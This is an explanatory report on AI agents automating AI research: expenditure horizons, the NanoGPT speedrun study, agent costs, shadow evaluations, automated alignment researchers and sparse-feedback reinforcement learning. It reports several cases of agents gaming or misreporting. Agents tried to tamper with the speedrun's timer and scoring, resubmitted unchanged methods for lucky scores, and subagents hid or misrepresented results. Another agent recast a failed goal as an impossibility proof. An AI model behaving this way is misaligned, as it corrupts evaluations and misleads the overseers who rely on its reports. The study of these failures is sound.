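An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which it and a person make equal progress. The agent makes more progress than the person on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. In the apple example, people catch up with the agent at about $2,300, when both have picked 40 apples. The measure counts wages, the price of running the model and the cost of experiments in the same unit. The horizon exists only if the agent's returns fall faster than a person's. METR notes that if people never caught up across frontier AI research, that would count as automated research under many definitions.

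The expenditure horizon overstates what the agent saves. In the example, a sensible buyer would stop paying for the agent at about $700, when it has picked 35 apples. People would need about $1,940 to pick as many, so the agent saves about $1,240, roughly half the horizon. METR considers this "cost saving" a slightly better measure of an agent's economic value, but harder to estimate.

### METR's NanoGPT study

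In July 2026, METR measured expenditure horizons on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants must reach a fixed error on unseen text using eight Nvidia H100 chips, but they can change almost anything about the training method. Between May 2024 and April 2026, they set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to less than two.

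The contest is small, but its results can be useful elsewhere. Its third record introduced Muon, a method for updating a model's weights during training, which developers have since used in much larger models such as Kimi K2. Progress has also been fairly steady, and results are cheap to check, so METR could estimate how much an improvement costs.

#### The cost of human progress

METR interviewed two prolific contributors about six of their records, which had taken 142 hours and brought a total speed-up of 9.8%, or about 14 hours for each 1%. METR also had a language model read the code and discussion behind each record and estimate the effort. For the six records, the model's estimates were about 37% too low, so METR multiplied all its estimates by 1.58. The two methods suggested about 16 hours of work per 1%. At $150 an hour, this costs $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

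As the training time fell from three minutes to one and a half, each further 1% cut took about the same amount of work. This was surprising, because the easy ideas should have been running out. One contributor thought that better tools and intuition had made up for the growing scarcity of ideas. METR doubts that the amount of work would stay so stable over a wider range.

The estimate is more likely to be too low than too high. It leaves out the work of people whose papers inspired a record and of anyone who tried to set one and failed. One contributor also reported spending about 500 hours over the year thinking and talking about ideas. That adds about 28 hours to each of his 18 records, while the six records in the interviews took 24 hours on average. Counting such time could double the estimate for a 1% speed-up.

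#### What the agents achieved

METR gave six models one long run each, starting from the 78th record, which had a training time of 85.56 seconds. Each agent had 32 H100 chips and could spend up to $10,000 on model use and experiments over five days. METR had first tried an older starting point, but some models remembered later records and reused their ideas. None showed knowledge of records after the 78th.

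Training times vary from run to run, so when an agent tests many changes, some will seem to help only by luck. METR therefore ran the solutions with claimed improvements more than 40 times. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared, so their expenditure horizons were zero. The other four models had horizons of $600 to $3,300. The best were Claude Opus 4.8, with a speed-up of about 1.5% and a horizon of $3,300, and GPT-5.5, with about 1% and $2,300. At METR's rate, people would have achieved a 4% speed-up with $10,000.

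METR also asked the speedrun's maintainer which changes would be good enough to merge into the shared code. The table lists the larger ones.

| Model | Change | Estimated speed-up | Maintainer's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Shorter schedule, with a larger share of steps in the last stage | 0.6–0.8% | Mergeable, good |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Less text in view for some layers during the last stage | 0.6% | Mergeable, less general |
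| Claude Opus 4.8 | Training past the end of the schedule until the model reaches the target | 0.55% | Reject, brittle |
| GPT-5.5 | Averaging the output layer's weights before the final check | 0.5% | Mergeable, good |
| GPT-5.5 | Freezing part of the network just before the target | 0.5% | Reject, brittle |
| GPT-5.5 | Faster loading of training data | 0.4% | Mergeable, good |

The individual estimates add up to more than the speed-ups that METR confirmed. The maintainer would have merged about 70% of the ideas, but these accounted for only about 60% of the speed-up from Claude Opus 4.8 and 50% of the speed-up from GPT-5.5. The mergeable ideas therefore gave speed-ups of about 0.9% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.5% for GPT-5.5, which people would have produced for roughly $2,250 and $1,250 respectively.

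The maintainer most liked the faster data loading, which GPT-5.5 found by measuring how long each training step took. He described most of the agents' work as "fiddling with knobs" that would be less useful for other models. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants, most of them new combinations of a few settings. The rejected changes were tuned so closely to the contest's target that they would probably be useless anywhere else. In early versions of the task, agents also tried to cheat more directly, so METR moved the timer and the scoring into files the agents couldn't edit.

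The contest's history doesn't establish that agents have only shallow ideas. METR classified the first 77 records and found four that credited an AI agent alongside a person. None of the four contained a deep idea, but recent human records picked at random looked much the same. Shallow ideas also help a lot on a problem that few people have worked on. Shallow and moderately deep changes accounted for about a 21-fold speed-up in the contest, out of 31-fold overall.

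The spending curves only partly fit the apple-picking model. The older agents found little and then stopped improving, as the model predicts. But GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 kept gaining a similar amount each time their spending doubled, up to thousands of dollars. People still overtake such agents, because their gains grow with every dollar rather than with every doubling. The newer agents seem to have slowed down without reaching a fixed limit.

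#### How firm the figures are

The expenditure horizons depend heavily on the assumed cost of human progress.

| Assumed human cost of a 1% speed-up | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold change in the assumed human cost changes the horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 by a factor of 120. At $1,000 per 1%, people overtake the agents before the agents have found their main improvements, and the ranking of the two models changes. At $10,000 per 1%, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 is larger than the budget for its whole run. The speed-ups of about 1% and 1.5% are more reliable results because they don't depend on the human cost.

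METR's harness, the software through which the agents worked, was also wasteful. The agents had constant access to 32 chips and ran many experiments, which made up about 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. But cutting this cost would have a limited effect on the agents' horizons. Even if Claude Opus 4.8 had found its 1.5% improvement for almost nothing, its horizon could rise only from $3,300 to $3,750, the amount people would need to spend to match it. For GPT-5.5, the limit is about $2,500. To exceed these limits, the agents would have to find more improvements.

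One run per model on one problem can't support a general ranking. The 78th record already included some changes by agents, which left less for other agents to find. Companies may also have trained their models on the speedrun, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has said whether it did.

The study's largest gap is that every agent worked alone. In a laboratory, a researcher can discard an agent's brittle ideas and suggest better ones. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* reports a small randomised experiment in which people working with an agent got the code behind published research running again about twice as fast. Reproducing old results is easier than improving a training method that dozens of people have already refined, so the effect on the speedrun could be smaller. METR also cites a 2025 experiment by Becker and colleagues as evidence that people with AI tools can do worse than people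 without them. A trial on the speedrun, with contributors working with and without agents, would be more informative than further runs by agents alone.

OpenAI has tested a later model on a similar problem. The agent has a single H100 chip, and its score is the share of the original training time that it eliminates. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol. The best human solution scores 72.38%. Unlike METR, OpenAI didn't compare people and agents on equal budgets. METR's agents also had to improve on the record itself, whereas OpenAI's starting code is slow enough that methods people have already found make training more than three times faster. A model can therefore score well by rediscovering or remembering those methods.

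### What agent labour costs

Ord argued in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025) that the price of running agents may matter more as tasks get longer. If so, comparing humans and agents on the same budget will matter more too. He defines an agent's hourly cost as the price of running it on a task at its 50% time horizon, divided by the time a person would need for that task. If running the agent costs $20 and a person would need two hours, the hourly cost is $10, however long the agent takes.

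Cost matters for forecasts because METR reports the best performance it can get from a model, whatever the price. If time horizons triple in a year and the cost per task also triples, agents stay as competitive with people as before. If the cost rises faster than the horizon, the newest agents can do longer tasks, but it may be some time before anyone can afford to use them for those tasks.

Ord took his figures from a METR chart that showed how each model's time horizon grew with spending. People cost about $120 an hour on it. At their cheapest, the agents ranged from $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for o3. Near the limit of what a model could do, the price was much higher:

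- Grok 4 rose from $0.40 to $13 an hour.
- GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks.
- o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of one and a half hours.

For GPT-5, the price of a whole task rose from about $10 to $240, while the task's length less than tripled. Ord also found that models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs. He called this moderate evidence that unsustainable inference spending was driving part of METR's trend.

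His figures also show that the same task costs less with newer models. A task of one and a half hours cost $350 an hour with o3, while GPT-5 could do somewhat longer tasks for $120 an hour and shorter ones for much less. So costs can rise at the limit of each new model's ability while the cost of any particular job falls. A laboratory could keep its costs down by giving agents tasks well within their reach, but those tasks would be shorter than the headline horizon.

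Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replied that agents cost only about 3% as much as human labour on tasks at their 50% horizon. If a person costs $120 an hour, this would be $3.60, against the $120 that Ord calculated for GPT-5. Part of the difference may come from METR's chart, which used estimated prices for OpenAI's models that Ord suspected were several times too high. The cost also depends on where on the curve it is measured, because near a model's limit a large increase in spending extends the horizon only slightly.

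OpenAI's use of its own agents provides a rough check on the 3% figure. Its average researcher directs nearly six days of agent work each day, which at customer prices would cost about twice the researcher's pay. A day of agent work therefore costs about a third as much as a day of a researcher's time. This is well above 3%, but the two figures measure different things, since an agent may do more or less in a day than a person. OpenAI also pays less than its customers to run its own models.

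#### Paying for failures

At its 50% horizon an agent fails half the time, and someone has to pay for those runs too. If each attempt has the same chance of success, the average cost of one success is

(a + v) / p

where a is the cost of an attempt, v is the cost of checking it and p is the chance that it succeeds. Consider a task that takes a person 16 hours and costs $1,920. At Redwood's 3%, an agent's attempt costs about $58.

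| Human time to check each attempt | Cost per success | Share of the human cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | $115 | 6% |
| 1 hour | $355 | 19% |
| 4 hours | $1,075 | 56% |

When people have to check an agent's work, their time costs more than the agent. A four-hour review would cost half as much as doing the task by hand, even if the agent were free. But at the $120 an hour that Ord calculated for GPT-5, the agent would cost twice as much as a person before any review.

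The formula underestimates the cost where an agent fails at the same task every time, which seems to happen often in METR's data. Suppose the agent attempts each task once, a person spends an hour checking the result, and a person then redoes the half of the tasks that the agent got wrong. The average cost per task is about $1,138, or 59% of the human cost. A cheaper agent would barely reduce this, since $960 of it pays for redoing the failures.

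Failures waste less work when a problem has a numerical score, because the score replaces much of the checking and a run that falls short of its goal may still produce a useful gain. METR still had to repeat its measurements many times and ask an expert which gains were worth keeping.

A failed run also uses up time. Anthropic gave agents 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins that would bind to one target but not to a very similar one. Claude Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early version of Claude Opus 5 had two runs. In one, it gave up part of the goal and delivered 17 unranked designs. In the other, it delivered nothing and was silent for the last eight hours. It spent too much time checking its own work in both runs.

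#### Paying for experiments

Comparing wages with the price of running a model leaves out the cost of experiments, which RE-Bench's cost curves also omitted. In the NanoGPT study, experiments made up most of the cost, so a $10,000 run would still have cost about $7,000 to $9,000 if the model had been free. One human contributor spent about $3,000 on chips for all 18 of his records. Contributors usually tried their ideas on a single chip and rented a full set only for the final tests, and one told METR that a lack of ideas had limited them more than a lack of compute.

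METR expects experiments to be a large share of the cost of frontier research, whether humans or agents do the work. Testing whether a change to pretraining helps a frontier model may take millions of dollars of training compute. If one test costs $1 million, a 40-hour week of a researcher's time at $150 an hour adds $6,000, or 0.6%. If an agent were free to run but needed two tests to find what the researcher finds with one, its research would cost almost twice as much.

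## Open-ended research projects that last days or weeks

In the NanoGPT speedrun, everyone agrees that progress means a shorter training time. Most research projects have no such measure. A team that wants to understand why a model behaves in a certain way must decide what to measure, how much evidence is enough and when to drop an idea.

### The shadow evaluations

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents two open-ended research projects, using a method they call a shadow evaluation. They give an agent ample resources and the central question of a paper that isn't public yet, then ask the paper's authors to grade the result like a conference submission. The answer isn't in the agent's training data or online, and the reviewers have worked on the question for months.

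Other groups have sent AI-written papers to blind peer review, where reviewers don't know who wrote a paper. Kirgis and colleagues consider acceptance weak evidence. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, has twice had two separate committees review the same papers, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A second round of reviewing would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and report only the successes.

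The two questions came from papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026:

- The "Personas" project examined whether a language model's stable patterns of behaviour break down into separate traits that researchers can control by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training.
- The "TabPFN" project concerned models that make predictions from tables, such as medical records. The task was to build an alarm that goes off when new data has changed so much that the model's accuracy drops, but stays silent when the change is harmless.

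The agent was Claude Opus 4.8, running in software called OpenClaw. For each project it had six days, $3,000 of credit for running the model, further credit for GPU time, its own virtual machine and full web access. It could delegate work to other agents, check its spending at any time, and request a review from an agent that saw only the finished paper. People intervened to fix a software bug, extend the original five-day deadline by a day, and ask for a more readable rewrite.

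The original authors rejected both papers.

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 (reject) | 1 of 6 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

David Africa of the AI Security Institute objected that the agent in the Personas paper seemed to have picked its five traits by hand and had measured them mainly by counting words from a list for each trait. Training a model on cheerful text and then counting cheerful words could make the agent's control over the trait look better than it was. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto objected to the main conclusion of the TabPFN paper. The agent had concluded that no signal from inside the model could work after trying a few that didn't.

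The agents did the engineering without help. They ran hundreds of experiments, debugged rented GPU machines that kept crashing, and wrote code to reproduce every result. Before the experiment, nine of eleven coauthors had expected an agent to get stuck on errors it couldn't resolve. The literature reviews also impressed both reviewers, who found the agents' first hypotheses similar to their own early ideas. The Personas agent produced a minor finding that interested Africa, which was that training a model on only the style of misaligned answers didn't make it misbehave more broadly.

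### Where the projects went wrong

The agents' problems began when their first ideas failed. Each agent started with its most ambitious hypothesis, tested it on a small or artificial dataset, got a weak result and moved on to something less interesting. The Personas agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and ruled them all out within fourteen hours.

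Quick tests are a poor basis for deciding whether to drop an idea. Suppose a small experiment has only a 30% chance of showing that a good idea works. An agent that drops every idea after one failed test will discard 70% of its good ideas, and has a 34% chance of discarding three in a row. The agents tested their boldest ideas first, so they dropped those first.

Neither agent started over, although both had several days left and could have launched a fresh agent with no information about the failed attempts. They did rerun experiments and add checks. The TabPFN agent changed its goal instead of its approach, and wrote a paper arguing that the kind of alarm it had failed to build was impossible. The design of the experiment may have encouraged this, since the agent had to deliver a paper and couldn't just report that it had no answer.

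The agents' internal AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, which made the papers more honest but did not improve the research. The reviews mixed serious objections with many minor ones, and the agents gave both similar weight. One outside reviewing tool was more lenient and recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited its verdict in their final reports.

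Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI systems may be better at judging research than at producing it. Their evidence can't establish this, because both of the papers reviewed were bad, and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

The Personas agent used just over a third of its model credit and the TabPFN agent about 40%, even though their instructions encouraged them to spend the rest. Both agents also lost track of other instructions as the days passed. Their papers exceeded the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

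### How far the result carries

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew an AI had written them. The reviewers had also answered the same questions and may have preferred their own approach. Bias alone probably doesn't explain the low scores, since the internal AI reviewer, which had no competing paper, also rejected every draft.

A larger gap is that nobody gave a human researcher who was new to the question six days and $3,000 for comparison. The original authors spent much longer on their papers and used far more GPU time, so the experiment compares a week of an agent's work with months of human work. Extra time might not have helped the agents much, since they had committed to a direction on the first or second day and left money unspent. But a person might also have failed to write a publishable paper in a week.

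The software could also have limited the agents' performance. The OpenClaw bug forced the team to reset the TabPFN run 14 times and the Personas run five times, and the agent lost some of its working memory each time. To test this explanation, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own agent software. Whenever the agent stopped early, the software had another model review the paper and then made the agent resume work.

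The second model did better in one respect, finding and using a dataset with a real change in the data. Otherwise it failed in similar ways: its experiments were too small, it made no new contribution, and its draft had badly formatted figures. It also managed its budget badly, but in the opposite way, spending all $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses. It had little credit left when it began to scale up a promising solution. These similar failures make it unlikely that a fault in OpenClaw explains the whole result, although both runs dealt with the same question.

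In a companion essay, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledge that they are known for a particular position on recursive self-improvement. According to the paper, some of the core team think runaway self-improvement is unlikely to come soon. The team recruited coauthors with other views, who still disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or had become locked into their first conclusions. The team couldn't test Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research. The team plans further runs with Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5.

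### Earlier attempts and a wider sample

Similar problems appeared with the models of 2025. For *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) built a chain of six agents that took a project from idea to paper with little human help. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did most of the planning and evaluation, while Claude models wrote and ran the code. The researchers began with more than 135 published papers, let the system generate ideas from them, and chose four after asking the papers' authors for advice.

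Three of the four projects failed. In one, the system was supposed to combine two complex methods for planning in a simulated world. When training hit time limits after 1% of the steps, the system switched to a simpler standard method, which was easier to run but no longer tested the idea. In another, the system went ahead with a comparison even though its baseline, the existing method it had to beat, performed 95% below published results, so any improvement would have been meaningless.

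The fourth project showed that a promising way to detect jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules, doesn't work reliably. The paper was one of 48 accepted from 254 valid submissions to Agents4Science 2025, an experimental conference that required AI systems as first authors. Researchers still had to intervene once when the experiment produced degenerate output that the agents hadn't flagged, and again during writing to tone down exaggerated claims.

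Trehan and Chopra ran each project only once or twice and didn't measure how often each kind of failure occurred. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) reports failure counts for a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, on 100 research tasks. The most common failure, labelled "Uncorrected-SelfAware", occurred in 82 runs. The label suggests that the agent recognised a problem but didn't fix it, which resembles the caveats in the shadow evaluations. Claims went beyond the evidence in 77 runs, and 74 runs had mismatches involving the implementation.

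Agents' honesty may depend on the set-up. Kirgis and colleagues found no attempt by their main agents to hide or misrepresent results. Agents working under the main agents hid or misrepresented results five times, but the main agents were told to check their work and caught every case.

### Whether length itself is the obstacle

Agents have finished much larger jobs than a conference paper. In July 2026, agents ported Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The port came to 535,496 lines and took 11 days, nearly 49,000 lines a day. Few people could read code closely at that speed, so such a project depends on automatic checks. A port is unusually easy to check because the old program defines the correct behaviour, so tests written for it can also test the new one. Rust's compiler, which turns the code into a working program, also rejects code that breaks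 strict rules about types and memory.

Anthropic reported a similar case from April 2026, when Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is about ten hours per fix. The job was therefore more like 800 separate tasks of about a day each than one four-year task, and a mistake in one fix wouldn't necessarily ruin the rest.

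Agents can also work on a research question for a long time if their results can be scored. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents an open question in AI safety: how to train a strong model using only the supervision of a weaker one. The score runs from 0%, the weak model's performance, to 100%, the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. According to Anthropic, two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed all the experiments, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules.

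Anthropic extended this work in August to ten common faults in models, such as deception and sycophancy (the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken beliefs). In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about half an hour on one chip and received a score. It then posted the result for the other agents and tried again.

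The score combined three to five public tests. For each test, the researchers calculated

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

which is the share of the gap to a perfect score that the method closed. They then took the geometric mean across the tests, so a method that improved three tests but left a fourth unchanged scored zero. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. On all ten faults, the top-ranked method also improved a further test that the agents had never seen.

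The researchers compared the agents with 28 people who had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and together they submitted 30 ideas for seven of the faults. The agents overtook the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Running the five agents for that long cost roughly $130 in model use, at about $4 an hour each, plus the cost of the chips. Eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200.

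Chen, Wen and Kirchner point out that the comparison was uneven, because the people never saw how their ideas scored and couldn't revise them. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, and picking the best favours lucky scores. The comparison mainly shows how valuable feedback is when each attempt takes half an hour.

A second experiment bears more directly on human judgement. The researchers started 30 new runs with one human idea each and let another 30 choose their own direction. Both groups did about equally well. When an experiment takes half an hour, a poor first idea wastes little time, so good taste can make little difference. If each experiment took three days, five agents working in parallel would need 90 days for 150 attempts, and a good first choice would save weeks. The authors expect harder faults to require experiments this long, because some appear only after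 a model has worked for days.

In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours improving an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model. It closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full training. Anthropic calls the result an early positive signal. However, Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same automated audit that produced the final score, and the audit covered only the ten faults.

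The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually by resubmitting an unchanged method to try to get a better score by chance. A monitor could recognise this because the rules were clear. In an open-ended project, someone first has to decide whether repeating an experiment is good practice or an attempt to get a better result by chance.

Kirgis and colleagues saw the same contrast with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, which built and released an iPhone app on its own in a similar set-up. The evidence suggests that a task's length alone doesn't stop agents. They can work for days with continual feedback from tests or scores, but they go wrong within hours when they have to judge their own progress.

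### Measuring research taste

Anthropic's comparison of next steps is the most direct attempt to measure this judgement. Its two win rates, 64% for Claude Mythos Preview where the researcher had taken a detour and about 20% for Claude models where the researcher had chosen well, give a rough idea of how close the models are. If detours make up a share d of all decisions, the model's overall win rate is

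0.64d + 0.20(1 − d)

This exceeds 50% only when d is above about 0.68, so researchers would have to take a detour at more than two-thirds of their decisions before Mythos Preview chose better than they did overall. The calculation is only a guide, because it assumes that the 20% applies to that model and treats small and large improvements alike. But it suggests that a model can be useful before it matches a good researcher. A person who is stuck could ask it for a second opinion and ignore the bad suggestions.

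Anthropic also reported that Claude succeeded in 76% of its most open-ended coding sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In these sessions, the engineer doesn't know in advance what the answer looks like. Another Claude model judged the sessions and counted one as a success if Claude clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. This result is compatible with the two rejected papers because the tasks are different. The engineer brings a problem worth solving and can usually tell whether it has been solved, whereas the agents in the shadow evaluations had to work out for themselves what would make an interesting answer.

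### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set targets of an "intern-level" research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*. On 6 September, OpenAI announced that it had reached the first target. The company defines a research intern as a system that handles clearly specified tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

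The definition leaves out the part of research that the agents failed at in the shadow evaluations, because a system can qualify as an intern even if people define every problem and decide what to do with every result. OpenAI also relied on its own measurements to judge that it had met the target.

More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully still needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. An intervention could be anything from a short clarification to a rescue, so the share doesn't show how much work the agents saved people. But it suggests that agents were far from reliable on their own at tasks lasting half a day, let alone several days.

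Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, wrote that OpenAI's agents produce more than three days of research output for each human working day. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* interprets the figure, 3.1 days, as the amount of work OpenAI hands to agents, not the number of researchers they could replace. This more cautious reading is better supported, since researchers may have to discard some of that work.

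### What human experts still contribute

In each of the successful research projects, people chose the problem and built the scoring method. Chen, Wen and Kirchner propose a general division of labour in which people choose or build the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people refine the best ones. Building the tests takes expertise. When agents in their study worked towards a single test, their methods didn't carry over to others, so someone had to know which set of tests would capture the real problem.

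People also have to decide which results to trust. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that research on vaguely defined questions could look convincing but contain errors that both people and agents miss. Nguyen spotted the faulty conclusion in the TabPFN paper because he had worked on the same problem and knew the earlier research. A laboratory with thousands of agents would need many such reviews, possibly on questions that no one there has studied.

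This limits AI progress only to the extent that progress comes from open-ended research. Anthropic argues that major new ideas arrive years apart and that most progress comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. Even if Claude never develops good research taste, each researcher could direct far more work. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that agents can speed up narrow tasks such as making AI systems more efficient, but they doubt that this will lead to self-improvement in all areas.

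Anthropic's argument works only while people can find enough good directions for the extra work. A researcher who directs ten times as many projects but picks worthwhile ones half as often makes five times as much progress, and must pay for the compute that all of them use. The company has found that its staff generate far more ideas with Claude than they can pursue. Choosing among those ideas has become more valuable now that carrying them out is easier.

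The evidence that people are still better than AI agents at open-ended research projects is consistent but limited. It rests largely on two unpublished papers, four earlier projects with older models and a comparison of single decisions inside one company. A stronger test would cover dozens of unpublished questions and give the newest agents the same week and the same budget as human researchers who are new to the topic. Reviewers wouldn't know which papers came from people.

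## Learning long tasks from little feedback

Laboratories could try to train agents to judge their own progress better, but that training also depends on feedback, and a project that lasts weeks produces very little.

### How a model learns from a score

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. Reinforcement learning comes later and takes place in environments, which are simulated workplaces with files, tools, a task and a grader. Typical tasks include building a new feature and debugging an application, according to Mechanize, a company that sells environments to AI laboratories. The model attempts the task, the grader scores the result, and the training software makes the model more likely to repeat the choices it made in high-scoring attempts.

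In a common version of this method, the model attempts each task several times and the software compares each score with the group's average:

A_i = R_i − (R_1 + … + R_n) / n

Here R_i is the score of attempt i, and A_i determines how much training raises or lowers the probability of what the model did in that attempt. Suppose an agent tries to fix a bug eight times and succeeds twice, scoring 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The average score is 0.25, so A_i is +0.75 for each success and −0.25 for each failure. If all eight attempts fail, every A_i is zero and the model learns nothing.

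The method can work well on software tasks that take many steps. In *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), it raised a 72-billion-parameter model's success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, from 11% to 39%.

### Why long tasks cost more to learn from

Longer attempts use more compute and time. In *KLong*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a model to reproduce published AI research, a task that can take an agent more than 12 hours. They judged reinforcement learning on complete attempts infeasible. A laboratory can run thousands of attempts in parallel, but each adjustment to the model normally has to wait for a batch to finish. At 12 hours a batch, a thousand adjustments take 500 days.

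Starting new attempts before the last adjustment is ready would save time, but the model would then learn from an older version's behaviour. AI researcher Beren Millidge warns in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) that language models train poorly this way. Even tiny numerical differences between the software that runs the attempts and the software that trains the model can make training collapse.

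Success also becomes rarer as tasks get longer. An agent that succeeds half the time has a 0.4% chance of failing eight attempts in a row, while one that succeeds once in a hundred attempts has a 92% chance. The laboratory therefore pays for many attempts from which the model learns nothing.

A single score at the end of a task doesn't show which steps led to it. If an agent makes 300 good decisions and then deletes the wrong file, the training software discourages all 301 decisions equally. These errors average out over many attempts because good decisions appear more often in successful ones, but a longer task has more decisions to sort out. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) argues that the noise in this feedback can grow exponentially with task length. A survey, *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), finds no universal rule for this growth, because the noise also depends on the attempts themselves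 and on the average the software compares them with.

### One bit per attempt

Information theory gives a way to measure how little a long attempt teaches. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, its pass-or-fail result carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This is at most 1, and it falls as success becomes rare because another failure is no surprise.

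| Chance of success | Bits per attempt | Bits per million tokens, attempts of 10,000 tokens | Bits per million tokens, attempts of 10 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 100 | 0.1 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 47 | 0.047 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 8 | 0.008 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 1.1 | 0.0011 |

When attempts grow from ten thousand to ten million tokens, the signal per token falls a thousandfold. If the success rate also drops from 50% to 1%, the signal per token falls about 12,000-fold in total.

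In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Ord compared reinforcement learning with pretraining. A token of text provides up to 16 bits of information early in pretraining and, by his estimate, about 3 bits for most of it. He guessed that OpenAI's o3 needed about a million tokens for a task that takes a person an hour and a half. At 3 bits per token, a million tokens of pretraining would provide about three million bits, while a million tokens spent on such a task would provide at most one bit.

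Ord pointed out several weaknesses in his argument: the figures are ceilings on what a model could learn, much internet text is of little use, and graders can give partial credit. He also had to explain why reinforcement learning had worked so well. His best guess was that it teaches narrow skills in depth and that the drawback is a lack of breadth. DeepMind's early game-playing systems became superhuman at single games, but training on one Atari game usually made it harder to learn another.

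### How the argument holds up

Millidge used to agree with Ord but now thinks bits are the wrong thing to count. Reinforcement learning often produces strong gains in as few as ten adjustments. If each adjustment used a thousand attempts, the results would carry at most 10,000 bits, the equivalent of 1,250 characters of plain text.

His best evidence is a comparison with another way of using the same attempts, which is to keep the successful ones and train the model to predict them token by token, as in pretraining. This method provides far more bits but works less well. Millidge's explanation, which he calls speculative, is that most of those bits concern incidental wording, whereas the score reflects only whether an attempt succeeded. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) argues similarly that the rewards from k pass-or-fail attempts carry at most k bits but separate the useful signal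 cleanly from the noise.

Millidge still accepts that the shortage of information in the feedback matters. Reinforcement learning can improve skills a model nearly has, but it can't teach the model a language from scratch. It works only if the model already succeeds occasionally, so laboratories first add "mid-training" on text that resembles the target tasks. For month-long research projects, they would need records of such projects, which are much rarer than finished papers.

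#### Partial credit

A grader that gives marks from 0 to 100 can provide at most 6.7 bits per attempt, which makes up for little of a thousandfold loss. Partial credit helps mainly because it lets the software learn from failures. The software learns nothing from eight failed attempts that all score zero, but it can tell which came closest if their marks differ.

Researchers are also trying to give credit to individual steps. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines a score for the whole attempt with comparisons between single steps, in proportions that depend on the model's uncertainty at each step. This method had the highest average success rates of those compared on two benchmarks, although both use simulated environments much simpler than a research project. According to the survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026), no single training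 recipe is best, because smaller models benefit from staged rewards while larger ones learn faster from simpler rewards.

#### Starting with short tasks

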